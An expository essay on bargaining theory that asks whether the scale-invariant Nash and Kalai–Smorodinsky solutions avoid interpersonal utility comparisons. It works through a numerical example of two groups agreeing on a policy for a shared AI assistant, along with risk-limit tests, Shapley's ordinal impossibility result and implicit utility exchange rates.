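# Whether scale-invariant bargaining solutions really avoid interpersonal utility comparisons

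## What are the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, and what is an interpersonal comparison?

Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies situations in which several parties can all gain by reaching an agreement but prefer different agreements. A bargaining solution is a rule that takes a description of such a situation and returns one outcome. The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known rule in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed its main rival in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975).

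Such a rule can be read as a prediction of what rational bargainers will agree to, which is how Nash meant it, or as a prescription like one an arbitrator would give. Kıbrıs (2008) treats both readings as legitimate in a survey of the field, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. Questions of fairness arise mainly when the rule is read as a prescription.

Both rules give the same outcome whatever units we use for each party's utility, and textbooks commonly conclude from this that neither rule compares one person's utility with another's. Whether that conclusion holds depends on what the utility numbers mean. Suppose two groups, A and B, share an AI assistant and must agree on a single policy for it. They can choose one of three policies or a lottery among them, such as a coin toss between P and R. If they fail to agree, neither group gets the assistant.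 The table gives each group's utility, with no agreement at 0.

| Policy | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 10 |
| Q | 6 | 8 |
| R | 9 | 0 |

The example treats each group as if it were one person with settled preferences, which is a large simplification for any real group.

### What the utility numbers record

The figures are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) set out. They represent a person's preferences over lotteries, and one can find them by offering the person gambles. Group A likes R best and is indifferent between P and no agreement. If A is also indifferent between Q for certain and a gamble that yields R with probability 2/3 and no agreement otherwise, then Q lies two thirds of the way from no agreement to R. With no agreement at 0 and R at 9, Q is at 6. For B, the gamble is between P and no agreement, and B is indifferent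 between that gamble and Q when the chance of P is 80 percent. With no agreement at 0 and P at 10, Q is at 8.

Nash built the bargaining problem on utilities of this kind. His illustration is a Mr. Smith who expects a Buick tomorrow, or a Cadillac, or a coin toss between them. If Mr. Smith can rank any two such prospects, and the ranking is transitive, continuous and consistent when prospects enter into larger lotteries, then there is a function u that gives a higher number to whatever he prefers and that averages over chances:

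u[pX + (1 − p)Y] = p·u(X) + (1 − p)·u(Y)

The function is not unique. If u represents Mr. Smith's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. The choice of b sets the zero of the scale and the choice of a sets its unit, and neither affects what he prefers. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with different zeros and units.

Some facts about the numbers stay the same under any such change. For A, the step from P to Q is twice the step from Q to R, whether the numbers are 0, 6 and 9 or 0, 60 and 90. But A's favourite policy has a 9 and B's has a 10 only because of the unit chosen for each group, and the groups' choices among lotteries don't determine how those units compare.

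### Comparing levels and comparing units

An interpersonal comparison is a judgment that relates one person's utility to another's. It can concern levels (who is better off), as in "A is worse off under P than B is under R," or units (who gains or loses more), as in "moving from P to Q benefits A more than it harms B."

The table appears to support the judgment about P and Q only because of the scale chosen for B's numbers. A gains 6 and B loses 2, but the theory allows us to multiply B's numbers by 10, and then A still gains 6 while B loses 20. Adding a constant to one group's numbers can reverse a comparison of levels, but it does not affect comparisons of units, because the constant drops out of every difference. A person could therefore believe that one can tell who gains more from a change but not who is better off. Utilitarianism, which maximises the sum of utilities, needs comparable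 units, while a rule that gives priority to the worst-off person needs comparable levels. A table of gains over no agreement gives no information about levels, since one group might be far better off than the other before bargaining starts.

For much of the twentieth century, economists distrusted both kinds of comparison. The British economist Lionel Robbins did the most to spread this distrust, through a 1932 essay. He argued that choices show how one person ranks the options and that introspection cannot show what another person feels, so no observation can settle whether one person is more satisfied than another. In his view, anyone who makes such a comparison brings in a value judgment from outside economic science. Many readers thought he was claiming more than this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice* (2004), Robbins explained in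 1981 that he had meant to clarify the normative status of these comparisons, which he considered useful and necessary.

By then, John Hicks, Nicholas Kaldor and other proponents of a "new" welfare economics had given up interpersonal comparisons and were left with the Pareto principle, on which a change is an improvement if everyone benefits from it. Most policies hurt somebody, so the principle seldom ranks them. In the example, it rules out failing to agree, because both groups prefer Q to that, but it cannot rank P, Q and R. Kenneth Arrow, the founder of modern social choice theory, went further than Robbins and wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* contrasts this with the view of the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that a planner ranking social alternatives may need comparable information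 about welfare and may be justified in using it.

The worry predates these economists. Binmore's *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (2009) opens with Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, remarking that one might as well add 20 apples to 20 pears as add one man's happiness to another's. A rule that could choose between P, Q and R without comparing people's utilities would be valuable because it would go beyond the Pareto principle and still avoid the judgments that Robbins had placed outside economic science.

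### The bargaining problem and four solutions

A bargaining problem is a pair (S, d). S is the set of all combinations of utilities that the parties can reach by unanimous agreement. The disagreement point d gives the utilities they get if they reach no agreement, which any one party can impose by refusing. Theorists usually assume that S is closed, bounded and convex, and that at least one outcome in S is better for everyone than d. S is convex because the parties can agree to lotteries. For example, an even chance of Q or R gives A 7.5 and B 4, which is halfway along the straight line between the two policies.

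The model leaves out everything else about the negotiation, so two physically different disputes with the same S and d count as the same problem. Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to this feature of the whole approach.

In the example, d is (0, 0) and S is the quadrilateral with corners at (0, 0), (0, 10), (6, 8) and (9, 0). An outcome is efficient if no party can gain without another losing. The efficient outcomes here form a bent line from P to Q to R. Each of the four solutions below selects a point on that line.

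A party's gain, g, is its utility from an outcome minus its utility at the disagreement point. Its largest possible gain, I, is the most it could gain while no other party falls below its own disagreement utility. The ideal point lists these largest gains for all parties. Here it is (9, 10), which no policy or lottery can achieve.

The Nash solution is the feasible outcome with the largest product of gains:

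maximise g(A) × g(B)

The product is 0 at P, 48 at Q and 0 at R. Lotteries do no better than Q. Shifting a probability s from Q to R changes the gains to 6 + 3s and 8 − 8s, so the product falls to 48 − 24s − 24s². Shifting it from Q to P also lowers the product. The Nash solution is therefore Q for certain.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient outcome that gives every party the same fraction of its largest possible gain:

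g(A) / I(A) = g(B) / I(B)

At Q, group A gains 6 of a possible 9, about 67 percent, and group B gains 8 of a possible 10, or 80 percent. To equalise these fractions, the groups must adopt R instead of Q with some probability s. Setting (6 + 3s)/9 equal to (8 − 8s)/10 gives s = 2/17, so they adopt Q with probability 15/17 and R with probability 2/17. The expected gains are about 6.35 for A and 7.06 for B, each 12/17 of the group's maximum.

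The egalitarian solution, which Kalai introduced in 1977, is the best outcome at which the gains themselves are equal:

g(A) = g(B)

Here 6 + 3s must equal 8 − 8s, so s is 2/11. The groups adopt Q with probability 9/11 and R with probability 2/11, and each gains about 6.55.

The utilitarian solution is the outcome with the largest sum of utilities:

maximise u(A) + u(B)

The sums are 10 for P, 14 for Q and 9 for R, so the choice is Q. This calculation does not use the disagreement point, and in other problems the utilitarian solution can leave a party worse off than no agreement would.

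### The axioms behind the two rules

Nash laid down conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only one rule, maximizing the product of gains, meets them all. One condition is efficiency. Another is symmetry, which requires that parties in interchangeable positions receive equal gains. A third, independence, requires that if some options are removed but the original solution is still available, it remains the solution.

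Nash makes the freedom to change units part of his set-up rather than an item on his numbered list. He places each party's zero at the anticipation of no cooperation, notes that each utility function can still be multiplied by any positive number, and treats the resulting graph as determined only up to such changes of scale. Later writers make this a separate axiom, scale invariance, under which changing the zero or the unit of any one party's utility leaves the chosen outcome unchanged. Kalai (2007), in *Games in Coalitional Form*, adds that the axiom also rules out any method that uses information from outside the game, even if that method is itself insensitive to scale.

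Kalai and Smorodinsky likewise proved that four axioms single out one solution. They kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced independence with individual monotonicity. This axiom requires that a party not end up with less when the feasible set grows and the other party's largest possible gain stays the same.

The two solutions respond differently to small changes in the example. Adding a fourth policy with gains of (9, 7) keeps every earlier option available and leaves the ideal point at (9, 10). The Nash solution moves to the new policy, whose product is 63, so B's gain drops from 8 to 7 even though the groups can now do more together. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about (6.92, 7.69), which is an improvement for both. Deleting P from the original three policies leaves the Nash solution at Q, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to Q with probability 3/4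 and R with probability 1/4. B's gain falls from 7.06 to 6 because B's largest possible gain drops from 10 to 8, even though the groups were never going to adopt P.

Theorists have argued for decades over which of these results is harder to accept. Scale invariance is common ground between the two camps.

### Multiplying one group's numbers by ten

Suppose we multiply group A's utilities in the table by 10, from 0, 6 and 9 to 0, 60 and 90, and leave B's unchanged. A's preferences stay the same, and A would accept and refuse the same gambles.

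| Solution | Choice in the original units | Choice after multiplying A's numbers by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Q | Q |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Q with 15/17, R with 2/17 | Q with 15/17, R with 2/17 |
| Egalitarian | Q with 9/11, R with 2/11 | P with 26/31, Q with 5/31 |
| Utilitarian | Q | R |

The Nash solution does not change because every product of gains is ten times larger, so the same outcome still has the largest product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not change because A's gain and A's largest possible gain have both grown tenfold, so the ratio between them is the same.

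The egalitarian solution changes drastically. Equal gains now occur at about 9.68 each, on the line between P and Q, and the groups adopt A's least favoured policy about 84 percent of the time. In the original units, A's gain has fallen from 6.55 to 0.97. The utilitarian solution shifts in A's favour instead. The sums are now 10, 68 and 90, so R wins and B gets nothing beyond its disagreement utility. Multiplying A's numbers by 3 would have been enough to produce this result. Larger numbers therefore hurt A under the egalitarian solution and help A under the utilitarian one, even though nothing about A has changed.

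Kıbrıs shows the same thing with an imagined negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff t between 0 and 1. The Union's payoff is 1 − t and the candidate's is t. Doubling the Union's payoff function leaves the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky tariffs at one half but raises the egalitarian tariff to two thirds. Kıbrıs concludes that the egalitarian rule treats the parties' payoffs as comparable, and so treats payoff functions as more than representations of preferences.

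Invariance covers only changes to the zero and unit of a utility scale. If the candidate's payoff is the square root of t, the candidate is more averse to risk, which is a real difference in preference. The Nash tariff is then one third and the Kalai–Smorodinsky tariff is about 0.38.

In Nash's numerical example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. At the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill's utility rises by 12 and Jack's by 5. Nash remarks that the utility functions are arbitrary, so we can't infer from these gains that Bill did better out of the trade. Doubling all of Jack's utilities would raise his gain from 5 to 10 without changing which goods are traded.

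Results like these are why theorists sort bargaining solutions into two families. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, puts Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky in the family that avoids interpersonal comparisons. The family that presupposes comparisons includes the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions, along with the equal-loss solution, under which each party falls short of its largest possible gain by the same amount. But Rachmilevitch also proved that the families are closely connected. A scale-invariant, continuous solution for two parties always gives each party at least the lowest of its utilitarian, egalitarian and equal-loss payoffs if and only if it always gives each party at least the lower of its Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky payoffs.

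Shapley (1967) also casts doubt on the division. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, he argued that bargaining by its nature tests how badly each party wants something, and that differences in utility become comparable between people in the process, whatever units the parties start with.

The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions give a usable answer only if someone first supplies comparable units of utility. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't need such units, but they still determine how much B gives up for A. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, for example, treats 6.35 for A and 7.06 for B as equal shares of their maximum possible gains. This leaves open whether the two solutions avoid comparing A with B or build in a comparison of their own.

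## What does scale invariance establish?

Multiplying A's numbers by ten was a single case, but the general proof takes only a few lines. Replace A's utility u by au + b and B's utility v by cv + e, where a and c are positive. A gain is the difference between two utilities on one scale, so b and e drop out:

new g(A) = a × g(A)

new g(B) = c × g(B)

Multiplying A's gains by a and B's by c multiplies the product of gains by ac at every outcome, so the same outcome still has the largest product. A's largest possible gain, I(A), becomes a × I(A), because rescaling doesn't change which outcomes leave B no worse off than disagreement. The factor a therefore cancels from g(A)/I(A), the fraction of that largest gain that A receives, and c cancels from g(B)/I(B) in the same way. An outcome that gave both groups the same fraction of their largest possible gains still does.

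The proof allows a and c to differ, which matters because the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions would also stay the same if both groups' units had to change by the same factor. Independent changes remove all information about how A's unit compares with B's, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions stay the same without that information.

### What follows from the proof

Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green's *Microeconomic Theory* (1995), a standard graduate textbook, draws the usual conclusion that a scale-invariant bargaining solution uses cardinal information about each person, such as the fact that A's step in utility from P to Q is twice the step from Q to R, but "does not in any way involve interpersonal comparisons of utilities". *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, a commentary on that chapter from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, quotes this claim and disputes it.

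The sentence is correct if it is read as a claim about inputs. An arbitrator can apply both solutions without knowing whether one group gains more than the other. The arbitrator needs to know which policies are available and how each group ranks lotteries over them and no agreement. If the groups' choices among gambles stay the same, the outcome is the same whether A's members would be overjoyed with Q and B's would barely notice it, or the reverse.

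Scale invariance establishes less than the words "not in any way" suggest. A rule that always selects A's favourite policy, R, is also scale-invariant, but it clearly isn't neutral between the groups. Invariance shows that we can apply a rule without a common unit of utility, but not what justifies the division that the rule produces.

### A definition without utility numbers

Multiplying A's gain by B's still looks like a strange thing to do with numbers that supposedly have no common unit. Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, showed how to define the solution without any multiplication. They describe a bargaining problem by the possible agreements, the event of disagreement, and each party's preferences over lotteries among these. An agreement y is then a Nash solution if it passes the following test for every alternative x and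 every probability p:

*If one party prefers x with probability p, and no agreement otherwise, to having y for certain, then the other party likes y with probability p, and no agreement otherwise, at least as much as having x for certain.*

Whenever one party would risk a breakdown to get an alternative, the other would run the same risk to keep the agreement. The first party might threaten steps that could end the talks, and the second would reply that it would rather take that risk than give way.

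In the running example, suppose that Q is the current proposal and A demands an even chance of Q or R. That would raise A's gain from 6 to 7.5, so A will press the demand as long as the risk of breakdown is below 1 − 6/7.5, or 20 percent. B's gain would fall from 8 to 4, so B would run any risk up to 50 percent to keep Q. Because B will accept a higher risk than A, B can resist the demand, and Q stands. The table gives this case and several others.

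| Agreement on the table | Demand | Largest risk the demanding group would run | Largest risk the other group would run to keep the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | A demands an even chance of Q or R | 20% | 50% |
| Q | A demands R | 33% | 100% |
| Q | B demands an even chance of P or Q | 11% | 50% |
| Q | B demands P | 20% | 100% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome | B demands Q | 11.8% | 5.6% |

Q survives each of these demands and any other. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, which gives A about 6.35 and B about 7.06, does not. B can demand Q while creating a 10 percent risk of breakdown, which gives B an expected gain of 7.2, more than 7.06. A has no reply, because insisting on the original agreement at the same risk gives it an expected gain of about 5.72, less than the 6 it would get by accepting Q.

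We used utilities to calculate the percentages, but we could find all of them by offering the groups gambles. For example, we could ask A whether it would prefer R with a 30 percent risk of breakdown to Q for certain, and then whether it still would at 35 percent.

The test agrees with the product rule for the following reason. Set each party's utility at no agreement to 0. To replace y with x, A would run a risk of up to 1 − u(y)/u(x). To keep y, B would run a risk of up to 1 − v(x)/v(y). B's limit is at least as high as A's exactly when

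u(y) × v(y) ≥ u(x) × v(x)

An agreement therefore survives every demand exactly when no alternative has a larger product of gains. Multiplying the gains is a convenient way to find such an agreement, but the product itself need not mean anything. Rubinstein and colleagues prefer their definition partly because it states the Nash solution in everyday language, and partly because it extends to people whose choices under risk violate expected-utility theory.

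De Clippel's (2009) *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* takes the argument further by restating Nash's axioms as well. It starts with a set of goods that two self-interested people might receive and each person's ranking of lotteries over those goods. The axioms concern these lotteries and rankings rather than points on a graph of utilities. They include versions of Nash's own conditions and a requirement that preferences between unavailable options not affect the outcome. Only the Nash solution satisfies them all. A similar theorem holds for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when the bargaining may involve more than one good. Expected utility functions appear in the results, but the axioms do not presuppose them.

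About the strongest argument that the rule avoids interpersonal comparisons is that its only inputs are two separate rankings, one for each person, and neither contains a unit that anyone could compare with the other's.

### Zeuthen's risk limits

In 1930, before Nash's paper, the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen built a theory of wage bargaining on comparing the risks that each side would run. Each side makes a proposal and then works out the largest risk of breakdown it would accept rather than give in completely to the other side's proposal. The side that would accept less risk makes the next concession.

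Suppose A opens by demanding an even chance of Q or R, worth 7.5 to A and 4 to B. B opens with an even chance of P or Q, worth 3 to A and 9 to B. By giving in, A would drop from 7.5 to 3, so its limit is 60 percent. B would drop from 9 to 4, so its limit is about 56 percent. B's limit is lower, so B has to move. Suppose it proposes Q. A would lose much less by accepting Q, so A's limit falls to 20 percent, while B's is now 50 percent. A has to move next, and it has to keep moving until it also proposes Q.

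Harsanyi (1956) connected this process with Nash's theory in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*. The side with the lower risk limit always has the proposal with the smaller product of gains. In the first round, the product is 27 for B's proposal and 30 for A's. Each concession has to raise the product enough that the other side must concede next, and the process ends where the product is largest.

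This has an obvious weakness as a description of how people negotiate. Saraydar (1965), in *Zeuthen's Theory of Bargaining*, objected that the bargainers ignore all earlier concessions and never consider any outcome except total surrender by one side. In the second round above, A has just seen B concede, yet still decides as if B might hold out for Q forever. The objection damages Zeuthen's account of the process more than it damages the test proposed by Rubinstein and colleagues, which checks whether an agreement can withstand demands and assumes nothing about a sequence of offers.

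### Do the risk limits compare people?

The test does compare one group's number with the other's. B can overturn the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome because 11.8 percent is more than 5.6 percent. Probabilities have a fixed zero and a fixed unit, so we can't multiply A's percentages by ten and leave B's unchanged. The egalitarian solution needs a common scale of this kind for utility, and the Nash solution seems to use one for risk.

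This scale measures willingness to risk a breakdown. We can find out whether B would run a larger risk than A by observing their choices, so Robbins's objection doesn't apply to that comparison. But we can't infer from the percentages which group gains more. Suppose the assistant is a lifeline for one group and a minor convenience for the other. As long as both groups rank the gambles as they do in the example, their risk limits will be the ones in the table, whichever group needs the assistant more.

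INET argues that a comparison still takes place. Suppose Tracy is dividing a cake with either Dick or Ahmad, who both prefer more cake to less but differ in how much a second slice adds to the first. Tracy's share then depends on which of them she faces. INET accepts that the Nash solution involves no judgment that one person has or gains more utility than another. But the solution does involve comparisons of the form "Jack's gain from two slices relative to his gain from one is greater than Jill's", and INET argues that these can also be called interpersonal comparisons.

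The Nash solution depends on how the two people's preferences differ in shape. It compares the ratios by which their gains grow, not the levels or units of their utility. A second slice might double Jack's gain and add only a tenth to Jill's, and Jill might still enjoy her second slice more than Jack enjoys his. Comparing the ratios is a real comparison between persons, but it is not the one that economists since Robbins have tried to avoid.

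How much this matters depends on what the rule is for. If it is meant to predict what bargainers will do, comparing their risk limits is a hypothesis about which side will back down first, and it needs no ethical defence. But an arbitrator who imposes the Nash solution gives B more because B would have taken larger risks. That needs a justification, which scale invariance doesn't provide.

Bastianello and LiCalzi (2019), in *The Probability to Reach an Agreement as a Foundation for Axiomatic Bargaining*, offer another interpretation of the product. A mediator can recommend an agreement but not impose it, and doesn't know how much each party will insist on. The mediator estimates how likely A and B each are to accept a given proposal. If their decisions are independent, the probability that both accept is the product of the two probabilities, so a mediator who wants a deal should maximise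 that product. With acceptance probabilities of 2/3 and 4/5 for Q, the chance of a deal would be about 53 percent.

These figures describe the mediator's beliefs about the parties, not how much anyone would enjoy the result. The same approach yields versions of the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions if the mediator thinks that the parties' decisions depend on each other in particular ways. For example, if the party that is harder to please will accept only when the other does too, the chance of a deal is the smaller of the two probabilities, and the mediator should make that as large as possible. The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions normally require comparable utilities, but they don't here because probabilities of acceptance already share a common scale.

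### Each group's attitude to risk still matters

As the European tariff example showed, a scale-invariant solution can still change when a party's attitude to risk changes. A change in risk attitude alters the relative spacing of the options on that party's utility scale. When the options are amounts of money or cake, economists call this spacing the curvature of the utility function.

In the original table, B is indifferent between Q for certain and an 80 percent chance of P. Suppose instead that B is indifferent between Q and a 40 percent chance of P, while A's preferences stay the same. B still prefers P to Q and Q to R, but its utilities are now 10, 4 and 0 instead of 10, 8 and 0. No change of zero and unit turns one set of numbers into the other. The Nash solution becomes P with probability 1/6 and Q with probability 5/6, which lowers A's gain from 6 to 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution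 becomes P with probability 4/19 and Q with probability 15/19, which lowers A's gain from about 6.35 to 4.74.

B may have become bolder or may have come to think less of Q, and we can't tell which from choices among gambles. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities combine attitude to risk and strength of preference in a single number. The textbook claim still holds, because the new number is a fact about B alone. But the two solutions depend on more than how each group ranks the outcomes, so A can lose out because B feels differently about a lottery.

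### Why a ranking of outcomes is not enough

A bargaining rule that used only each party's ranking of the possible outcomes would avoid these complications, but Shapley showed that no acceptable rule of this kind exists for two parties. Vidal-Puga (2015) states the result in *A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule*: the only efficient two-party rules that select the same outcome after every order-preserving change to the utility numbers are dictatorial.

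De Clippel gives a short proof of a closely related theorem, which we can follow using a reduced version of the running example. If we remove Q, the groups can agree only on P, R or a lottery between them. We set the utility of each group's best policy to 1. If the probability of R is x, A's utility is x and B's is 1 − x, so the efficient outcomes form a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

Now relabel the utilities. Replace A's number x by 2x/(1 + x), and replace B's number y by y/(2 − y). Both formulas keep the order of the numbers, so each group's ranking is the same as before. Since y is 1 − x along the line, the new utilities again add up to 1:

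2x/(1 + x) + (1 − x)/(1 + x) = 1

The relabelled problem therefore has the same set of utility pairs as the original. A rule that depends only on this set must select the same pair in both, say (1/2, 1/2). But if the numbers represent only rankings, the rule must also select the same lottery, and the utility pair for the even lottery between P and R has changed from (1/2, 1/2) to (2/3, 1/3). The two requirements conflict at every point on the line except its ends, where one group gets its favourite policy and the other gets nothing.

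Scale changes can't create this conflict. Multiplying A's numbers by anything other than 1 moves the line's endpoint at (1, 0), so the set of utility pairs changes. This is why cardinal utilities are admissible in a bargaining theory and purely ordinal ones are not. Shapley adds that some intermediate kinds of utility remain possible and that the argument doesn't depend on probabilities. His method for larger games attaches scaling weights to the players' utilities, which makes explicit the comparisons he thought bargaining produces.

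De Clippel explains why the theorem is consistent with the claim that the Nash solution needs only each person's ranking of lotteries. Shapley's argument assumes that a rule may depend only on the set of utility pairs. A rule defined on the underlying agreements can also depend on which lottery produces each pair. In the reduced example, the Nash solution is the even lottery between P and R, however we relabel its utilities. Shapley's result therefore shows that rankings of outcomes contain too little information for two-party bargaining when we have only the utility pairs. Each party's ranking of lotteries is enough to supply the missing information, so it need not be a comparison between the parties.

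With three parties, a bargaining rule can rely on rankings alone. Vidal-Puga describes one, named after Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik, that is efficient and treats the parties symmetrically. Its outcome stays the same under any change to the utilities that preserves each party's ranking. The rule starts at the disagreement point and finds a utility level for each party such that any two can just reach their levels while the third stays at its starting level. These levels become the new starting point, and the procedure repeats.

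Suppose three people are dividing one unit of a good and each person's utility is their share. The sequence starts at 0. When one person has 0, the other two can have 1/2 each, so the first levels are 1/2. When one person has 1/2, the other two can have only 1/4 each, so the next levels are 1/4. The levels after that are 3/8 and 5/16, and the sequence converges to 1/3. Each step depends only on whether a combination of levels is just attainable, and relabelling the utilities doesn't change that.

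With two parties, the same procedure never converges. In the running example, the first levels are the ideal point, (9, 10). If either party gets its ideal level, the other can get only 0, so the next levels are (0, 0), and the sequence keeps alternating between these two points. Dov Samet and Zvi Safra have extended the Shapley–Shubik rule to groups of more than three, so two-party bargaining is the exceptional case.

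### Information that invariance discards

A rule that ignores the scale of utility will go wrong if the scale carries relevant information. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler 2024) gives the example of an item worth $100 to one person and $50 to another. Peitler argues that if utility stands for willingness to pay, it seems reasonable to give the item to the first person. But scale invariance requires us to treat this case like one in which both value the item at $50, so the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions prescribe a coin toss in both cases.

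Bastianello and LiCalzi point out that if two risk-neutral people divide a cake worth 1 euro to the first and v euros to the second, the Nash division is the same whether v is 1 or 1,000. They think a mediator would want to know v, since it is likely to affect what the second person will accept.

De Clippel discusses an extreme example of the contrast from the economist John Roemer. Two risk-neutral people may agree on any lottery over three outcomes: the first gets a silver dollar, the second gets a Rolls-Royce, or neither gets anything. Both solutions give the dollar and the car equal probability. Attitudes to risk can't affect this, because each person can win only one prize and wants the highest possible chance of it. Roemer expected real bargainers to put much more weight on the dollar. De Clippel remarks that the first person might well give up the dollar so that the second could have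 the car, but the model assumes that people care only about what they receive.

We could use money to recover the lost information without measuring anyone's utility. One rule that de Clippel considers finds the certain sum of money that each person would consider as good as a proposed lottery, then chooses the lottery that makes the smaller of the two sums as large as possible. If the car is worth $300,000 to the second person, the rule gives the first person the dollar with probability 300,000/300,001. This result fits Roemer's expectation, and the rule uses only each person's own preferences. De Clippel's axioms exclude the rule because it depends on preferences over sums of money that nobody is offering. To get from individual preferences to the Nash solution, we must therefore accept that such preferences are irrelevant, and the example of the dollar and the Rolls-Royce gives some reason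 to doubt that they are.

The same standard gives an awkward result for the $100 item. To equalise the two sums, the first person must get the item with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, which makes each prospect worth about $33. Peitler would use the dollar values to give the item to the first person outright. So even people who agree that the values matter can disagree about whom to favour. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth, and the person who offers $50 may need the item more. Anyone who uses the dollar figures must therefore judge what a dollar means to each person. Scale invariance lets an arbitrator avoid that judgment, but only by ignoring the figures completely.

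When the utility scale is meaningful, Peitler recommends dropping invariance and maximising the plain sum of utilities. For ordinary von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, whose scale is not meaningful, Peitler defends the relative utilitarian solution. This sets each party's utility at 0 for disagreement and 1 for its best possible outcome, then selects the outcome with the largest total. In the running example, P and R each total 1 and Q totals about 1.47, so the rule selects Q. Changing A's unit has no effect, because dividing by A's utility from its best outcome cancels the change. The rule is therefore scale-invariant, like the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, even though it explicitly adds A's utility to B's.

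## Does the Nash solution set an exchange rate between people's utilities?

In any bargaining problem, we can find utility scales on which the Nash outcome both maximizes the sum of gains and gives every party the same gain. This is true even though the Nash solution, unlike Peitler's rule, only multiplies gains and so seems to need no scales for adding them. Rachmilevitch credits Harsanyi with first proving the result, in 1959, and Shapley with a slightly more general version in 1969.

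### The weights behind the Nash outcome

We find these scales by weighting each party's gains by the reciprocal of its gain at the Nash outcome. At Q, A gains 6 and B gains 8, so the weights are 1/6 and 1/8.

| Outcome | A's weighted gain | B's weighted gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| R | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome | 1.06 | 0.88 | 1.94 |

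If they accepted these scales, a utilitarian would choose Q because it has the largest total gain, and an egalitarian would choose it because it is the best outcome with equal gains. No pair of weights would lead both to choose the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. To make its gains equal, we would have to weight them by 1/6.35 and 1/7.06, and with those weights Q has a larger total, about 2.08 compared with 2.

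The proof for two parties relies on lotteries. Divide each party's gains by its gain at the Nash outcome, so that this outcome becomes (1, 1). By scale invariance, it still has the largest product, which is now 1. Suppose that some other outcome (x, y) had a sum above 2. The parties could agree on a lottery that yields (x, y) with a small probability t and the Nash outcome otherwise. The product of their expected gains would be

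[1 + t(x − 1)] × [1 + t(y − 1)] = 1 + t(x + y − 2) + t²(x − 1)(y − 1)

When t is small enough, the positive middle term outweighs the last one. The product would then exceed 1, which is impossible, so no outcome has a sum above 2. No outcome can therefore give both parties more than 1, so (1, 1) is both the utilitarian and the egalitarian solution.

The converse also holds. Suppose that on some pair of scales an outcome gives each party a gain of k, and no outcome has gains that sum to more than 2k. Two positive numbers that sum to at most 2k have a product of at most k², so this outcome has the largest product of gains and is the Nash solution, whatever scales we started from.

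Only the ratio of the weights matters. With weights of 1/6 and 1/8, the implied exchange rate at Q is 4/3 units on B's scale for one unit on A's. At this rate, neither move away from Q is worthwhile. If we move towards R, B loses 8/3 units for each unit that A gains, which is more than 4/3. If we move towards P, B gains only 1/3 of a unit for each unit that A loses, which is less.

### Shapley's view of the weights

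Shapley considered an outcome acceptable only if scaling the individual utilities by some such weights makes it both efficient and equitable. An efficient outcome gives the largest total payoff, and an equitable one shares the gains equally. According to Matveenko's *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights*, the economist Menahem Yaari described these two criteria as utilitarian and egalitarian in 1981.

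In a companion paper, *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) introduces "hypothetical exchange rates between the players' utilities" for cases where the parties have no money or other means of transferring utility. He chooses the rates so that the parties can reach the solution they would have reached with transfers, but without making any.

In the running example, suppose that A and B could exchange utility one for one in the original units. They would choose Q because it has the largest total, 14, and split that equally, 7 each. But Q gives A only 6, so B would have to transfer one unit of utility to A, which the groups cannot do. If 6 units of A's utility exchange for 8 of B's instead, Q still has the largest total and already gives each group half of it. No transfer is needed, so it doesn't matter that transfers are impossible.

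Shapley did not think this avoided interpersonal comparisons. He accepted that they are generally considered an unsound basis for a theory, but thought that they properly enter as a "nonbasic, derivative concept" that is "implicit in the solution". On this view, the textbook is right that nobody has to supply a comparison before the bargaining starts, but one exists once the parties have a solution.

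### Equal percentages

Dividing a cake gives another way to see the exchange rate. Let one person receive a share x of the cake and the other receive 1 − x, with utilities u and v that are 0 if they fail to agree. The Nash solution maximises u(x) × v(1 − x). At the maximum, a slightly larger x neither raises nor lowers the product, which requires

u′(x) / u(x) = v′(1 − x) / v(1 − x)

Here u′(x) is the rate at which the first person's utility rises with their share, so the left-hand side is a proportional rate of gain. Moving a tiny slice from one person to the other raises the recipient's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the giver's.

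Suppose, as in the second version of the tariff example, that the first person's utility equals their share of the cake and the second person's is the square root of theirs. If each has half, moving a hundredth of the cake to the first person would raise the first person's gain by 2 percent and lower the second person's by only about 1 percent, so the product of their gains would rise. The two percentages are equal, at 1.5, when the first person has two thirds of the cake, which is the Nash solution from that example. On the same utility scales, the egalitarian solution would give the first person about 62 percent of the cake, and the utilitarian solution 75 percent.

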